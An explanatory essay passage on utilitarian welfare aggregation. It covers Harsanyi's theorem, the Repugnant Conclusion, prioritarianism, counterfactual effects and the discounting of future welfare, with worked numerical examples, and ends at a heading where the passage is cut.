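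The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes in a survey of later work. One proposal, relative utilitarianism, gives everyone a scale that runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and weights all scales equally. This avoids having to judge how one person's welfare compares with another's. But if Ana stands to lose a leg and Ben merely prefers tea to coffee, each has one unit at stake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead assume that welfare can be compared between people. They add a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare, and show that everyone must then have the same scale. This yields equal weights, but applying them still requires comparing people's welfare.

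### Ways to resist it

An egalitarian may reject the step with the coin. One gamble leaves Ana and Ben equally well off however the coin lands, while the other always leaves one of them worse off than the other person. Anyone who thinks this inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer the gamble that leaves them equal, even though Ana and Ben are each indifferent between the two.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose it would be equally good to give the concert ticket to Ana or to Ben. Tossing a coin for it then has the same expected value as handing it to Ana, but many people think the toss is fairer and so better. One can reply that fair treatment is part of the outcome and should be included in its description. This may be right, but it has the same drawback as Ng's appeal to regret.

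*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi also implicitly assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that his theorem fails if they don't. Suppose Ana is 80 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 80 per cent sure that it won't. They consider a bet in which the winner gains 5 units of welfare and the loser loses 10. Each expects to gain $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$ units, so both want to bet, even though total welfare will fall by 5 whatever the weather. There is no obvious reason why a society that defers to people's tastes should also defer to their forecasts.

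Small departures from the premises change the conclusion only slightly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if society violates the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, its scale stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. The bound grows with the size of the violation, so it does not show that an egalitarian who departs far from the conditions must stay close to a weighted sum.

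Other people object to using a total because nobody experiences it. Gustafsson's *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* builds on an older argument that needs no total. Suppose we can save either Ana alone or both Ben and Cal. Saving Ana alone is as good as saving Ben alone, because it makes no difference who they are. Saving Ben and Cal is better than saving Ben alone, because it is better for Cal and worse for no one. So saving Ben and Cal is better than saving Ana. Gustafsson extends the argument to show that any utilitarian evaluation can be justified in this way. A critic of utilitarian verdicts must then find fault with one of the steps, not just object to adding up welfare.

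### A sum of what?

The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s to Harsanyi's view that his theorem justified utilitarianism, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The $u_i$ in the theorem represent how people rank gambles. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of welfare, and nothing in the premises implies that the $u_i$ measure welfare.

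Suppose a hedonimeter measures everyone's welfare $w$, and each person ranks gambles by the expected value of $u = \sqrt{w}$. If Ana and Ben both have welfare 5, the sum of their $u$ is $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. If one of them has 10 and the other has 0, the sum is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The equal outcome is better by Harsanyi's formula, but a utilitarian must rank the two outcomes equally because total welfare is 10 in both. The theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when the person who receives it is worse off.

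The same curve describes attitudes to risk. Someone with $u = \sqrt{w}$ would take welfare 5 for certain over an even chance of 10 or 0. Harsanyi's premises therefore imply that society should be averse to inequality if it is reasonable to be cautious with one's own welfare, and should maximise the sum of welfare if neutrality towards such risks is best.

One way to complete the argument is to assume that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Equal gains in $w$ then produce equal gains in $u$, and the utilitarian conclusion follows. The philosopher John Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight, since it implies that an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing it all is just as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support, noting that the other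 premises force everyone to have the same attitude to risk and that neutrality stands out for its symmetry. This doesn't seem enough, because the shared attitude could as easily be a cautious one.

Harsanyi hardly engaged with Sen's question. He replied that someone who chooses policies by adding up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, yet refuses to call those numbers welfare, is only camouflaging their utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that he missed the point but thinks he was right not to grasp it. She compares welfare to the size of cubic parcels. We can tell when one parcel is bigger than another, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that "welfare" was like this before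 the 1940s, when lives could be ranked but there was no definite fact about how much better one was than another. If so, Harsanyi could give the word a more precise meaning without changing the subject, and under that meaning his premises imply a (weighted) utilitarian sum.

Broome goes further and argues that the amounts of people's good get their meaning partly from ethical judgements about which benefits count for more, so the total matches overall goodness because of what the amounts mean. Jake Nebel disagrees and prefers to think that we have an independent way to compare people. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) acknowledges that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not accept that it closes the gap.

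The dispute depends on whether there is any unit of welfare other than Harsanyi's. Edgeworth and Ng thought they had one. A hedonist who agrees with them can ask whether Ana's choices between gambles track her pleasure, and may well find that they don't. Someone who has only a ranking of lives can adopt Harsanyi's unit without contradiction. But the objective is then more modest than it sounds, because what we call each person's welfare already includes their caution about risk.

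### How many people

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population, where the outcome with the highest total welfare also has the highest average. Maximising the total and maximising the average can favour different outcomes when an act affects how many people there will be.

Sidgwick wrote that utilitarians had never formally noticed this conflict. Political economists who followed Malthus often assumed that the ideal population is the one with the highest average happiness. Sidgwick argued instead that, if the goal is happiness on the whole, we should weigh what the additional people gain against what everyone else loses. On his view, the population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. He assumed that average happiness is above zero, since otherwise adding people would lower the total.

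One population has 100 people with welfare 10 each. A second has the same 100 people plus another 150, all with welfare 5. In the second population, the original people lose 500 units in total and the additional people add 750, so Sidgwick's rule favours it by 250 units.

| | 100 people at 10 | 250 people at 5 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 10 | 5 | 100 people |
| Total welfare | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 people |
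| Total above a critical level of 2 | 800 | 750 | 100 people |

The bottom row shows a view that the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed. We choose a critical level $c$, and each person contributes $w_i - c$ to the total. With $c = 2$, each life at 10 contributes 8 and each life at 5 contributes 3. The order reverses once $c$ exceeds about 1.67.

Setting a critical level involves the same arithmetic as moving the zero level, but it means something different. Someone who puts zero at 2 thinks that a life at 1 is bad for the person who lives it. On the view that the critical level is 2, a life at 1 is good for that person, but not good enough for its existence to improve the outcome.

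Utilitarians have mostly sided with Sidgwick. In *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism*, Nakano-Okuno (2011) counts both him and R. M. Hare, the leading utilitarian philosopher of the later twentieth century, as supporters of the total. Rawls, who rejected utilitarianism, thought that the average was its most credible form. Harsanyi also argued for the average. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and ranked outcomes by what that observer would prefer. The observer's expected welfare is the average welfare in that society. The thought experiment is awkward when populations differ, because it guarantees that the observer will exist, while a possible child may never exist.

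### The Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed what maximising total welfare implies for very large populations. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, at 100 units each, have a total welfare of one trillion units. Slightly more than 100 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 0.01 units each, have a higher total, so the total view ranks that outcome as better. Parfit gave the name Repugnant Conclusion to the general result that, however good the lives in the first population are, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

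Rejecting the total is not enough to escape this conclusion, because Parfit also had an argument that reaches it by small, plausible steps. The argument starts with 100 people at 10 and adds another 150 at 3, in some distant place, without affecting the first group. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the newcomers are glad to be alive and nobody has lost anything. The next step replaces this outcome with one in which all 250 people are at 6. This looks like an improvement, because the total rises from 1,450 to 1,500, the average rises from 5.8 to 6, and everyone is equal. If both steps are right, 250 people at 6 is no worse than 100 people at 10. By repeating the steps, we can reach an enormous population at 0.01.

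The average view blocks the first step, because adding the 150 people cuts the average from 10 to 5.8. But this implies that adding happy people who harm no one can make the outcome worse. More strangely, the view can favour creating miserable lives. If 100 people live in torment at −10 and we add another 100 at −8, the average rises to −9, so the outcome is better on this view. And if the average includes everyone who ever lives, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

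A critical level of 2 permits the steps above only until the additional lives fall below 2. One drawback is that adding worthwhile lives between 0 and 2 counts as a loss, so creating miserable lives can be better. Adding 100 people at 1 changes the total by −100, whereas adding 10 people at −5 changes it by only −70. The view also still allows some trades of quality for quantity. The 100 people at 10 contribute 800, and 80,001 people at 2.01 contribute slightly more. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 2 is. Raising the critical level makes this trade easier to accept but makes the preference for misery worse.

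A defender of the total must accept Parfit's conclusion, and some do so willingly. Torbjörn Tännsjö, for example, argues that ordinary lives, even comfortable ones, may not be far above zero, in which case the huge population would be living much as we do. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Stéphane Zuber and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists argued that a theory shouldn't have to avoid the conclusion to be worth considering. They did not all accept the conclusion, but each alternative also has implications that are hard to accept, and intuitions about trillions of people may be unreliable. This doubt about intuitions is fair for such large numbers, but it does less to dispel the unease many people feel about the much smaller trade of 100 people at 10 for 250 at 5.

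### Did Sidgwick lead utilitarianism astray?

The economist John Quiggin (2026) blamed this line of thought on Sidgwick in *Utilitarianism*, a January blog post against pro-natalism, the view that people should have more children. He pointed out that the early utilitarians, from Bentham to Mill, wanted to limit population. Francis Place, a member of their circle, took serious legal risks in the 1820s to spread information about contraception. On Quiggin's reading, the early utilitarians cared about the welfare of the people in a community, including the children who would actually be born, but not about hypothetical people whose existence might have raised the total.

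Quiggin wrote that Sidgwick introduced three errors within a few pages and offered little argument for them. He objected most to counting possible people, a practice he traced through Parfit to present-day longtermism. He also complained that Sidgwick had turned a public philosophy into a personal ethic, under which each of us must give a stranger's happiness the same weight as our own. He thought this ethic was impossibly demanding and open to absurd counterexamples about trolleys and stolen organs. Economists, by contrast, generally use social welfare functions to judge public policy for a fixed population, and compare different populations by their averages.

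The history is less damaging to Sidgwick than it appears. The early utilitarians believed Malthus, who held that unchecked population growth would push most people down to bare subsistence. Someone who expects that can favour both birth control and maximising total welfare, because extra people add little when their lives are near zero, and their arrival makes everyone else poorer. Sidgwick's rule also limits population, since growth should stop once crowding reduces welfare by more than the new lives add.

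On the personal ethic, one commenter on the post replied that Sidgwick neither expected nor wanted most people to calculate the general happiness. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because his standard of right conduct still applies to every private act.

The philosopher Chris Bertram raised a more serious objection, about possible people. Policies affect which people will be born as well as how many, so everyone in the next generation might never have existed if we had chosen differently. We therefore have no fixed group of "children who would actually be born" to compare with hypothetical ones. Bertram also doubted that one could limit concern to a single community, because a law passed in the United States affects people elsewhere.

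Quiggin answered with the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child. They should ask whether the family would be happier with the child or without. If they have the child, its happiness counts equally with their own, but if they don't, they owe nothing to a child who doesn't exist. This sounds sensible, but it leaves open how to compare the two families. Suppose the parents would be at 10 each without the child, and with the child they would be at 9 each and the child at 8. The total rises from 20 to 26, so if they go by the total, they are using Sidgwick's standard again. The average falls from 10 to about 8.7. If "happier" means a higher average, Quiggin has adopted the average view and must deal with its problems.

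Bertram objected that restricting the theory's scope to avoid unwelcome results is ad hoc, and thought the results were a reason to give up utilitarianism. Quiggin replied that the search for an ethical theory with sound axioms and unlimited scope was a nineteenth-century ambition that was bound to fail, as similar ambitions had failed in voting theory and mathematics. Governments change who exists when they set family benefits, fund contraception and decide how much to spend on the distant future, so a theory for public policy has to cover such changes, though it may not need to rank every imaginable population. The choice between projects A and B can also change who exists. If B's late gain consists of 100 new lives at welfare 10, leaving them out reduces B's total to 40, and A has the higher total.

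### Equality and priority

The same total welfare can be divided among the same people in many ways, and the formula ranks them all equally. Sidgwick noticed that other utilitarians had often ignored this, perhaps because two acts will hardly ever produce exactly equal totals. He thought it mattered in practice because our estimates are so rough that we often cannot tell which of two totals is larger, and then we need some other way to choose.

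Sidgwick proposed equality as the tiebreaker between distributions with the same total welfare. He thought it was the only principle of distribution that needs no special justification, since it is reasonable to treat one person like another when there is no apparent reason to treat them differently. So if Ana and Ben could have either 5 units of welfare each, or 10 and 0, he would choose 5 each. But he would have to prefer 11 and 0, if we were sure of the figures, because the total is higher.

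He also specified that he meant equality of happiness, not of the things that produce it. If the same money would make Ben happier than Ana, the utilitarian principle already requires giving it to Ben. In practice this usually favours the poor, because an extra £100 tends to add more happiness for someone who has little. But it can also favour someone who is already better off. If Ben is cheerful and easily pleased while Ana has a chronic illness that blunts most pleasures, maximising total happiness may mean giving more to Ben.

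Prioritarians object to that result. They give extra weight to gains for the worse off, and not merely to break ties. If the value of a person's welfare is its square root, Ana and Ben at 5 each have a combined value of $2\sqrt{5}$, or $\sqrt{20}$, the same as one of them at 20 and the other at 0. A prioritarian with this scale would therefore give up half of the larger total to help the worse-off person. Rawls's principle, if we apply it to welfare, is more extreme and ranks 5 each above 4 for one person and a million for the other.

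Giving priority to the worse off is different from valuing equality. Suppose Ana's welfare is 10, Ben's is 5, and we could lower Ana's to 5 without helping Ben. People who value equality for its own sake must say that this would be better in one respect. Prioritarians needn't, because they care how badly off Ben is, not how he compares with Ana, and the change only harms Ana.

*Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves 2015) distinguishes two theories called prioritarianism. In the first, welfare is a quantity understood independently of gambles, such as a hedonimeter reading. This version is consistent with all of Harsanyi's premises if it is also reasonable for people to be cautious with their own welfare. In the second, the prioritarian applies the extra weighting to von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers. Greaves argues that the intuition about helping the worse off does not support the second version.

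The second version also conflicts with the Pareto principle, even when only one person's welfare is at stake. Suppose Ana can have 4.5 units of welfare for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0, on a scale derived from her own ranking of gambles. The gamble is better for her because its expected value is 5. But if society takes square roots before calculating expected values, the certain option is worth about 2.12 and the gamble about 1.58. Society would then have to refuse her an option that is better for her and affects nobody else.

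## Which effects count, and whether later ones count less

An effect of an act is a difference between what happens if someone does it and what happens if they don't. Suppose a foundation pays for a project that a second foundation would otherwise have paid for. The project produces 100 units of welfare either way, so the first foundation's grant does not add them. The grant's effects are whatever follows from freeing the second foundation's money.

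An act therefore has effects only relative to some alternative. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes an effect as a switch from one event to another, because that is what matters when we compare two acts. Likewise, only differences in $V(a)$ matter when we use the formula to compare acts. If the people neither project affects have a combined welfare of 5 million units, A leads to a total of 5,000,100 and B to an expected total of 5,000,140. B is still ahead by 40, so we can leave out the 5 million.

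### The history that didn't happen

We observe only one of the two histories, and Hájek doubts that there is a definite second one to compare it with. In his example, someone helps an old lady across the street when they could have gone to the pub. The trip to the pub never took place, so it has no consequences, and we can only ask what its consequences would have been.

Suppose the world contains chance events, and that after the trip to the pub somebody would have tossed a coin. The coin might have landed heads and might have landed tails. Hájek concludes that it is false that it would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails. Robert Stalnaker, who developed one of the standard theories of statements about what would have happened, thinks it is indeterminate which way the coin would have landed. On either view, there is no true answer about how the toss would have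 come out, and the same problem arises for the enormous number of chance events in a few centuries of history.

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the difficulty lies in how we describe the act. A person can go to the pub in many slightly different ways, arriving a millisecond earlier or later, and these could lead to very different futures. Hájek thinks there is no fact about which of them would have occurred. We could describe the act more precisely, but then it would no longer be something a person can choose. Even if God revealed that arriving at one millisecond leads to paradise and arriving at the next leads to tyranny, nobody could time their steps well enough to use the information. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness.

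One reply is to hold the rest of the world fixed. For example, if I decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, most people would say that I would have won had I bet. Hájek answers that any act disturbs its surroundings, and that the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so very little is strictly independent of what I do. This seems to count against the claim about the bet too. Hájek is willing to accept that, since he thinks most statements about what would have happened are false, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

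Other philosophers hold that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else in the world determines. They compare claims about these facts to predictions such as "This coin will land heads", which can be true now even though the toss is a matter of chance. Hájek points out that the toss will settle the prediction, but nothing will ever settle a claim about a toss that never happens. Such facts could exist even if nobody can verify them, but it is strange for right and wrong to depend on them.

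Considering only short-term effects doesn't help. Suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads will immediately kill billions of people. Before the toss, it is neither true that billions would die nor true that they wouldn't. A standard based only on what would happen can't explain why connecting the device is so terrible.

Hájek's own solution is to use probabilities. Even if I stay away from the pub, there is a one-half chance of heads given that I go. The formula already contains probabilities of this kind, $p(s \mid a)$, so an effect becomes a difference between two sets of chances. These chances are also less sensitive to small details than the outcomes. He compares them with a Galton board, on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but if we move the release point to the left, the whole pile moves to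 the left.

That answers the problem about facts well, but it is less reassuring about the distant future. We have seen where the balls on a Galton board end up, whereas we know only the early effects of most acts.

### Ripples on a pond

Most people who think about consequences look only a few years ahead. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore asked what could justify this. An act may change the universe permanently, and any such change is relevant to whether the act was right. But nobody relies on forecasts beyond a few centuries, and we usually think we have acted rationally if we expect a balance of good within months or days. We must be assuming that later effects won't generally reverse that balance.

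Moore suggested a way to defend the assumption. Over time, events depend more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose. The act's influence spreads into trifling changes over a wide area, whereas most things that matter greatly are more prominent than such changes. He thought that in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence", at least for great goods and evils. But he admitted that he had not proved this, and wrote that without a proof we have no rational ground for saying that one act is even probably right and another wrong.

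Seventy years later, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that remote effects fade like the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. He noted an exception. If Adam and Eve had decided not to have children, there would have been no human race, and the difference would have grown with every generation. Smart thought they could still choose sensibly without knowing the details, as long as they had reason to expect each generation to be more happy than not.

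Smart thought that ordinary parents needn't worry about what happens thousands of years from now. If ecological limits determine the size of the future population, other people will have more descendants when these parents have none, and there is no reason to expect one family's descendants to be happier than another's. Smart said he didn't know how to prove the ripples postulate, though he found it plausible. He added that without it, any theory that includes a duty to help others would face as serious a problem as utilitarianism does.

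Smart's remark about parents gives a reason to expect no difference in welfare, but it doesn't show that effects fade. If other people's descendants take the place of mine, the world in a thousand years will contain different people who do different things, and the actual difference in welfare could still be enormous.

### Who gets born

Greaves rejects the ripples postulate by tracing the effects of one small act. Someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, so they delay some people and speed up others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does, in place of what the other child would have done, is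 an effect of stopping to help.

Such differences multiply over the generations. If the child and each descendant have two children, and no two descendants have a child together, the tenth generation contains 1,024 people who would not otherwise have existed. These people will in turn delay other people. Parfit had already made the same observation about ordinary acts and policies. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, adds that any act with lasting, widespread effects will lead to an almost entirely different population within several centuries.

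Changing which people are born need not change the total amount of welfare, because two children might live equally good lives and do equal good. But the ripples postulate requires the difference in value between everything one child does and everything another would have done to be smaller than the value of helping one person across a road. This is hard to believe for one pair of children, and even harder to believe for thousands of pairs.

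These changes of identity also matter for project B. If its late gain arrives in 200 years, the people who enjoy it almost certainly would not have existed without the project. Some people think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If we choose A, those people will never exist, so the choice is not worse for them. On this view B's late gain doesn't count, and A is the better choice.

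Wilkinson argues that avoiding counting future people in this way has serious drawbacks. Suppose a community can use up a resource or conserve it, that different future people will exist in each case, and that everyone's life will be worth living either way.

| | 100 present people | 1,000 future people | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it up | 10 each | 5 each | 6,000 | 5.5 |
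| Conserve it | 9 each | 9 each | 9,900 | 9 |

Using up the resource is better for the present people and worse for nobody. But conserving it leads to higher total welfare, higher average welfare and perfect equality. Anyone who ranks using it up above conserving it must deny that an outcome is better when it is ahead on all three measures. They could reply that totals and averages ignore who the people are, and that whether this matters is what is in dispute. Even so, they would have no objection to leaving every later generation at a welfare level of 5 when it could have been 9, as long as the policy also changed who was born.

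### Ten thousand coin tosses

Perhaps remote effects are large but cancel out, with the good ones offsetting the bad. Greaves answers this with the theory of random walks. Suppose an act has $n$ unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add 1 unit of welfare or subtract 1, and each independent of the others. Let $S_n$ be their sum. Its mean is 0. The variance of each effect, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is 1. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the sum is $n$, and the typical size of the sum is

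$$\sqrt{E[S_n^2]} = \sqrt{n}.$$

With 10,000 effects, the typical total is about 100 units in one direction or the other, and the chance that it falls within 10 units of zero is about 9 per cent. With a million effects, the typical total rises to 1,000 units.

The average per effect does shrink, from about 0.01 with 10,000 effects to 0.001 with a million, which may be why cancellation sounds plausible. But utilitarians are interested in the total. As a casino takes more bets, its average winnings per bet get closer to what it expects, while its total winnings stray further from the expected total.

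If helping the old lady is worth 10 units and has 10,000 unforeseen effects of this kind, the chance that it turns out better than walking past is about 54 per cent. Greaves concludes that we are never justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

Her model is deliberately simple. Effects could partly offset one another, as they would if Smart's ecological limits kept the population constant, and the total would then grow more slowly. They could also reinforce one another, as when one discovery makes another possible. But the cancellation argument succeeds only if effects offset one another precisely enough to keep the total below the value of a minor kindness, and there is no apparent reason to expect that.

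The *expected* total in this example is still zero, so the unforeseen effects don't change which act has the higher expected welfare. This depends on the effects being as evenly balanced as coin tosses, which is harder to defend for real choices.

### What a discount does to project B

Even if we know that B's late gain has a 1-in-10 chance of arriving, we might still give it less weight because it comes later. Sidgwick saw no reason to give later effects less weight, except that they are more uncertain.

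The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, was harsher. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He meant pure time discounting, which gives welfare less weight only because of its date. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, 1,000 units in 200 years have a present value of

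$$\frac{1{,}000}{1.01^{200}} \approx 137.$$

B is then worth $40 + 0.1 \times 137 \approx 54$, which is less than A's 100. A pure rate of about 0.26 per cent is enough to make them equal.

Because discounting compounds, a rate of 1 per cent a year reduces the weight of a unit of welfare by a factor of about 145 over 500 years. Preventing one death today would then be better than preventing 144 similar deaths 500 years from now.

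### Ramsey's rule

Economists discount future benefits for other reasons too. Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and his answer leads to a formula that separates these reasons.

Suppose society can spend a pound now or invest it for a year at interest rate $r$. Let $u'(c_0)$ be the welfare that an extra pound produces at today's level of consumption, and $u'(c_1)$ the welfare it produces at next year's. If we discount welfare at a pure rate $\delta$, investing the pound is worth $(1+r)\,u'(c_1)/(1+\delta)$. When society is saving the right amount, moving a pound from one year to the other makes no difference, so

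$$u'(c_0) = \frac{1+r}{1+\delta}\,u'(c_1).$$

An extra pound usually does less good for a richer person. Suppose its value is proportional to $c^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how fast it falls. If $\eta = 1$, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound, and if $\eta = 2$, it cuts the value to a quarter. When consumption grows at rate $g$, the equation becomes

$$1 + r = (1+\delta)(1+g)^{\eta},$$

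which for small rates is approximately

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. If $\delta$ is 1 per cent, $\eta$ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, we should discount extra consumption at about 3 per cent a year.

The growth term $\eta g$ applies to money. After 200 years of growth at 2 per cent, people would be about 52 times as rich as we are. With $\eta = 1$, a pound would do them about one fifty-second as much good, so a utilitarian has a reason to spend it on people now. But B's late gain is already in units of welfare. The estimate of 1,000 should already allow for how rich the recipients will be, so applying $\eta g$ would count their wealth twice. If future people are poorer than we are, $g$ is negative, which is a reason to give their money more weight than ours.

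This term is a rough guide even for money. In *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the term suits only very small changes in a person's wealth, and that most choices affecting later generations involve larger ones. The growth rate is also an average. If a flood in 2226 ruins a village that has stayed poor, the wealth of everyone else does not reduce the villagers' loss. Tarsney (2017) concludes in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that discount rates are at best a poor guide for climate policy, whether their defenders appeal to growth or to pure time preference.

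The chance of extinction is a separate reason for discounting. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity dies out. The chance that anyone is alive in 200 years is then $0.999^{200}$, or about 82 per cent. If we estimated B's 1-in-10 chance by assuming that people would survive, we should lower it to about 0.082, which makes B worth 122. If we already allowed for extinction, B stays at 140.

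A constant yearly risk of extinction reduces the expected value of later benefits just as a pure discount rate does, so economists often include it in the discount rate $\delta$. This is convenient, but it makes uncertainty look like a lack of concern for future people. The method also fails for projects that make extinction less likely, because they change a risk that the planner has treated as fixed.

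Ramsey's basic model left out the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy a nation's savings, which he considered its most serious omission. He thought a very low interest rate couldn't adequately account for such disasters, because they can destroy the original investment as well as the interest.

### Arguments for discounting welfare itself

Some economists favour a positive pure rate because people do care less about distant benefits. The choice of rate was a major issue in the dispute over Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the UK government. Stern set $\delta$ at 0.1 per cent, and only to allow for the risk of extinction. The climate economist William Nordhaus, whose model at the time used 1.5 per cent, objected that Stern's assumptions didn't fit the returns people demand on investments. At Stern's rate, project B wins by 122 to 100, but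 at Nordhaus's rate it is worth only about 45 and loses.

Interest rates mostly reflect how living people trade off their own spending at different times. People who don't yet exist can't lend or borrow, so their interests affect the rate only if someone alive cares about them. According to *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, the dominant tradition in economics has been sceptical of impatient preferences, and their present importance is fairly recent.

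Nordhaus is right to compare climate projects with other investments. If a government can earn 5 per cent elsewhere, a climate project that returns 2 per cent may be a poor way to help future people. This is a reason to choose the better investment for them, provided that somebody will pass on the proceeds, but it doesn't show that their welfare matters less.

Ramsey sounded less strict in private. In a talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that its present value at compound discount was almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate for public decisions in the paper. A person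 can consistently be unmoved by a distant disaster and think that a government should take it into account.

A stronger argument for discounting is that counting all generations equally demands too much of the present one. Ramsey's own illustration is striking. He assigned 8 units of utility to the best attainable standard of living and 3 units to spending £200 a year. His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the shortfall from the best attainable level. At £200, an extra pound is worth about one sixtieth of a unit. A family with an income of £500 should therefore save about £300, because

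$$300 \times \tfrac{1}{60} = 5 = 8 - 3.$$

Ramsey conceded that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow later argued that morality can't require such sacrifices of one generation, and that a positive pure rate is a reasonable way to limit them.

The saving required of earlier generations can also be limited without discounting later welfare. Ramsey assumed that no inventions would come along except those that depend on saving, but if later generations will be richer anyway, there is less reason to save for them. The result also depends on $\eta$, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. In a special case that Ramsey worked out, a society with no pure discounting should save a fraction $1/\eta$ of its income from capital, which is half if $\eta$ is 2 and a quarter if $\eta$ is 4. A high $\eta$ therefore reduces how much a poor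 generation should save for a rich one, without treating anyone's welfare as less important because of its date.

If the demand is still excessive, the problem may be how much anyone can be morally required to sacrifice. A duty to give to poor people abroad can also require great sacrifices, and people who think this duty is limited don't usually conclude that a foreigner's pain is less bad than their own.

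Others argue from family ties that a generation may perhaps favour its nearer descendants, since parents care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren. But this is a preference for relatives, not for earlier dates, so it also supports giving less weight to unrelated people alive today. There is no reason for it to weaken by the same percentage every year, either.

A discount rate that varies with distance in time can also make successive generations disagree about the same choice. Ramsey imagined people who discount heavily for the first fifty years and less after that. In 1928 they would use the lower rate to compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050. By 2000, people with the same attitude would use the higher rate for the same comparison and abandon their ancestors' plan. Any constant rate, including zero, avoids this conflict.

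Cowen argues that the pure discount rate must be the same within a generation as between generations. If we discounted people's welfare by their date of birth but did not discount within each life, a grandmother's headache would count for more than her grandson's equally bad headache on the same afternoon. If we discount by the date of the experience instead, the two headaches count equally, but a headache in her old age counts for less than the same headache in her youth. Cowen thinks it plausible that both rates are zero.

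Another argument for discounting, from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, is technical. If the future never ends, its total welfare may be infinite, and HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* explains how discounting makes such sums finite and therefore comparable. This helps with the calculation, but it doesn't explain why people who live later should matter less.

### The rates that governments use

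Governments publish discount rates for deciding which projects are worth their cost. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, used 3.5 per cent: 0.5 for pure time preference, 1 for the risk of catastrophe and other unpredictable changes, and 2 for growth, with $\eta = 1$. In the United States, official guidance from 2003 recommended 3 and 7 per cent. A 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2 per cent, and in 2025 the White House ordered a return to the 2003 version. A benefit of $1,000 in 200 years is worth about $19 today at 2 per cent, $2.70 at 3 per cent, and roughly a tenth of a cent at 7 per cent.

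The Green Book's discount rate fell in steps for benefits more than 30 years away, reaching 1 per cent after 300 years. Uncertainty about the right rate can justify this kind of decline, a topic Greaves covers in a survey of the debate over discounting. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. Over ten years, a pound is worth about 91p at the first rate and 61p at the second. The average is 76p, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.8 per cent. Over 200 years, a pound is worth 13.7p at 1 per cent and almost nothing at 5 per cent. The average is 6.8p, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.35 per cent. The equivalent rate falls towards 1 per cent because the lower rate accounts for nearly all of the distant value.

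These official rates apply to money, and most of the British figure allows for growth and catastrophe. Only the 0.5 per cent for pure time preference gives welfare less weight because it comes later. At that rate, project B's late gain falls from 1,000 units to about 369 and B's value falls to about 77, so A ranks higher.

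## Estimating remote effects that cannot be foreseen

The two-project example gives project B's late gain a 1-in-10 chance of occurring. A probability like this has to come from someone's judgement about what a project will lead to over 200 years, and some philosophers doubt that anyone knows enough to make that judgement.

### Lenman's bandit

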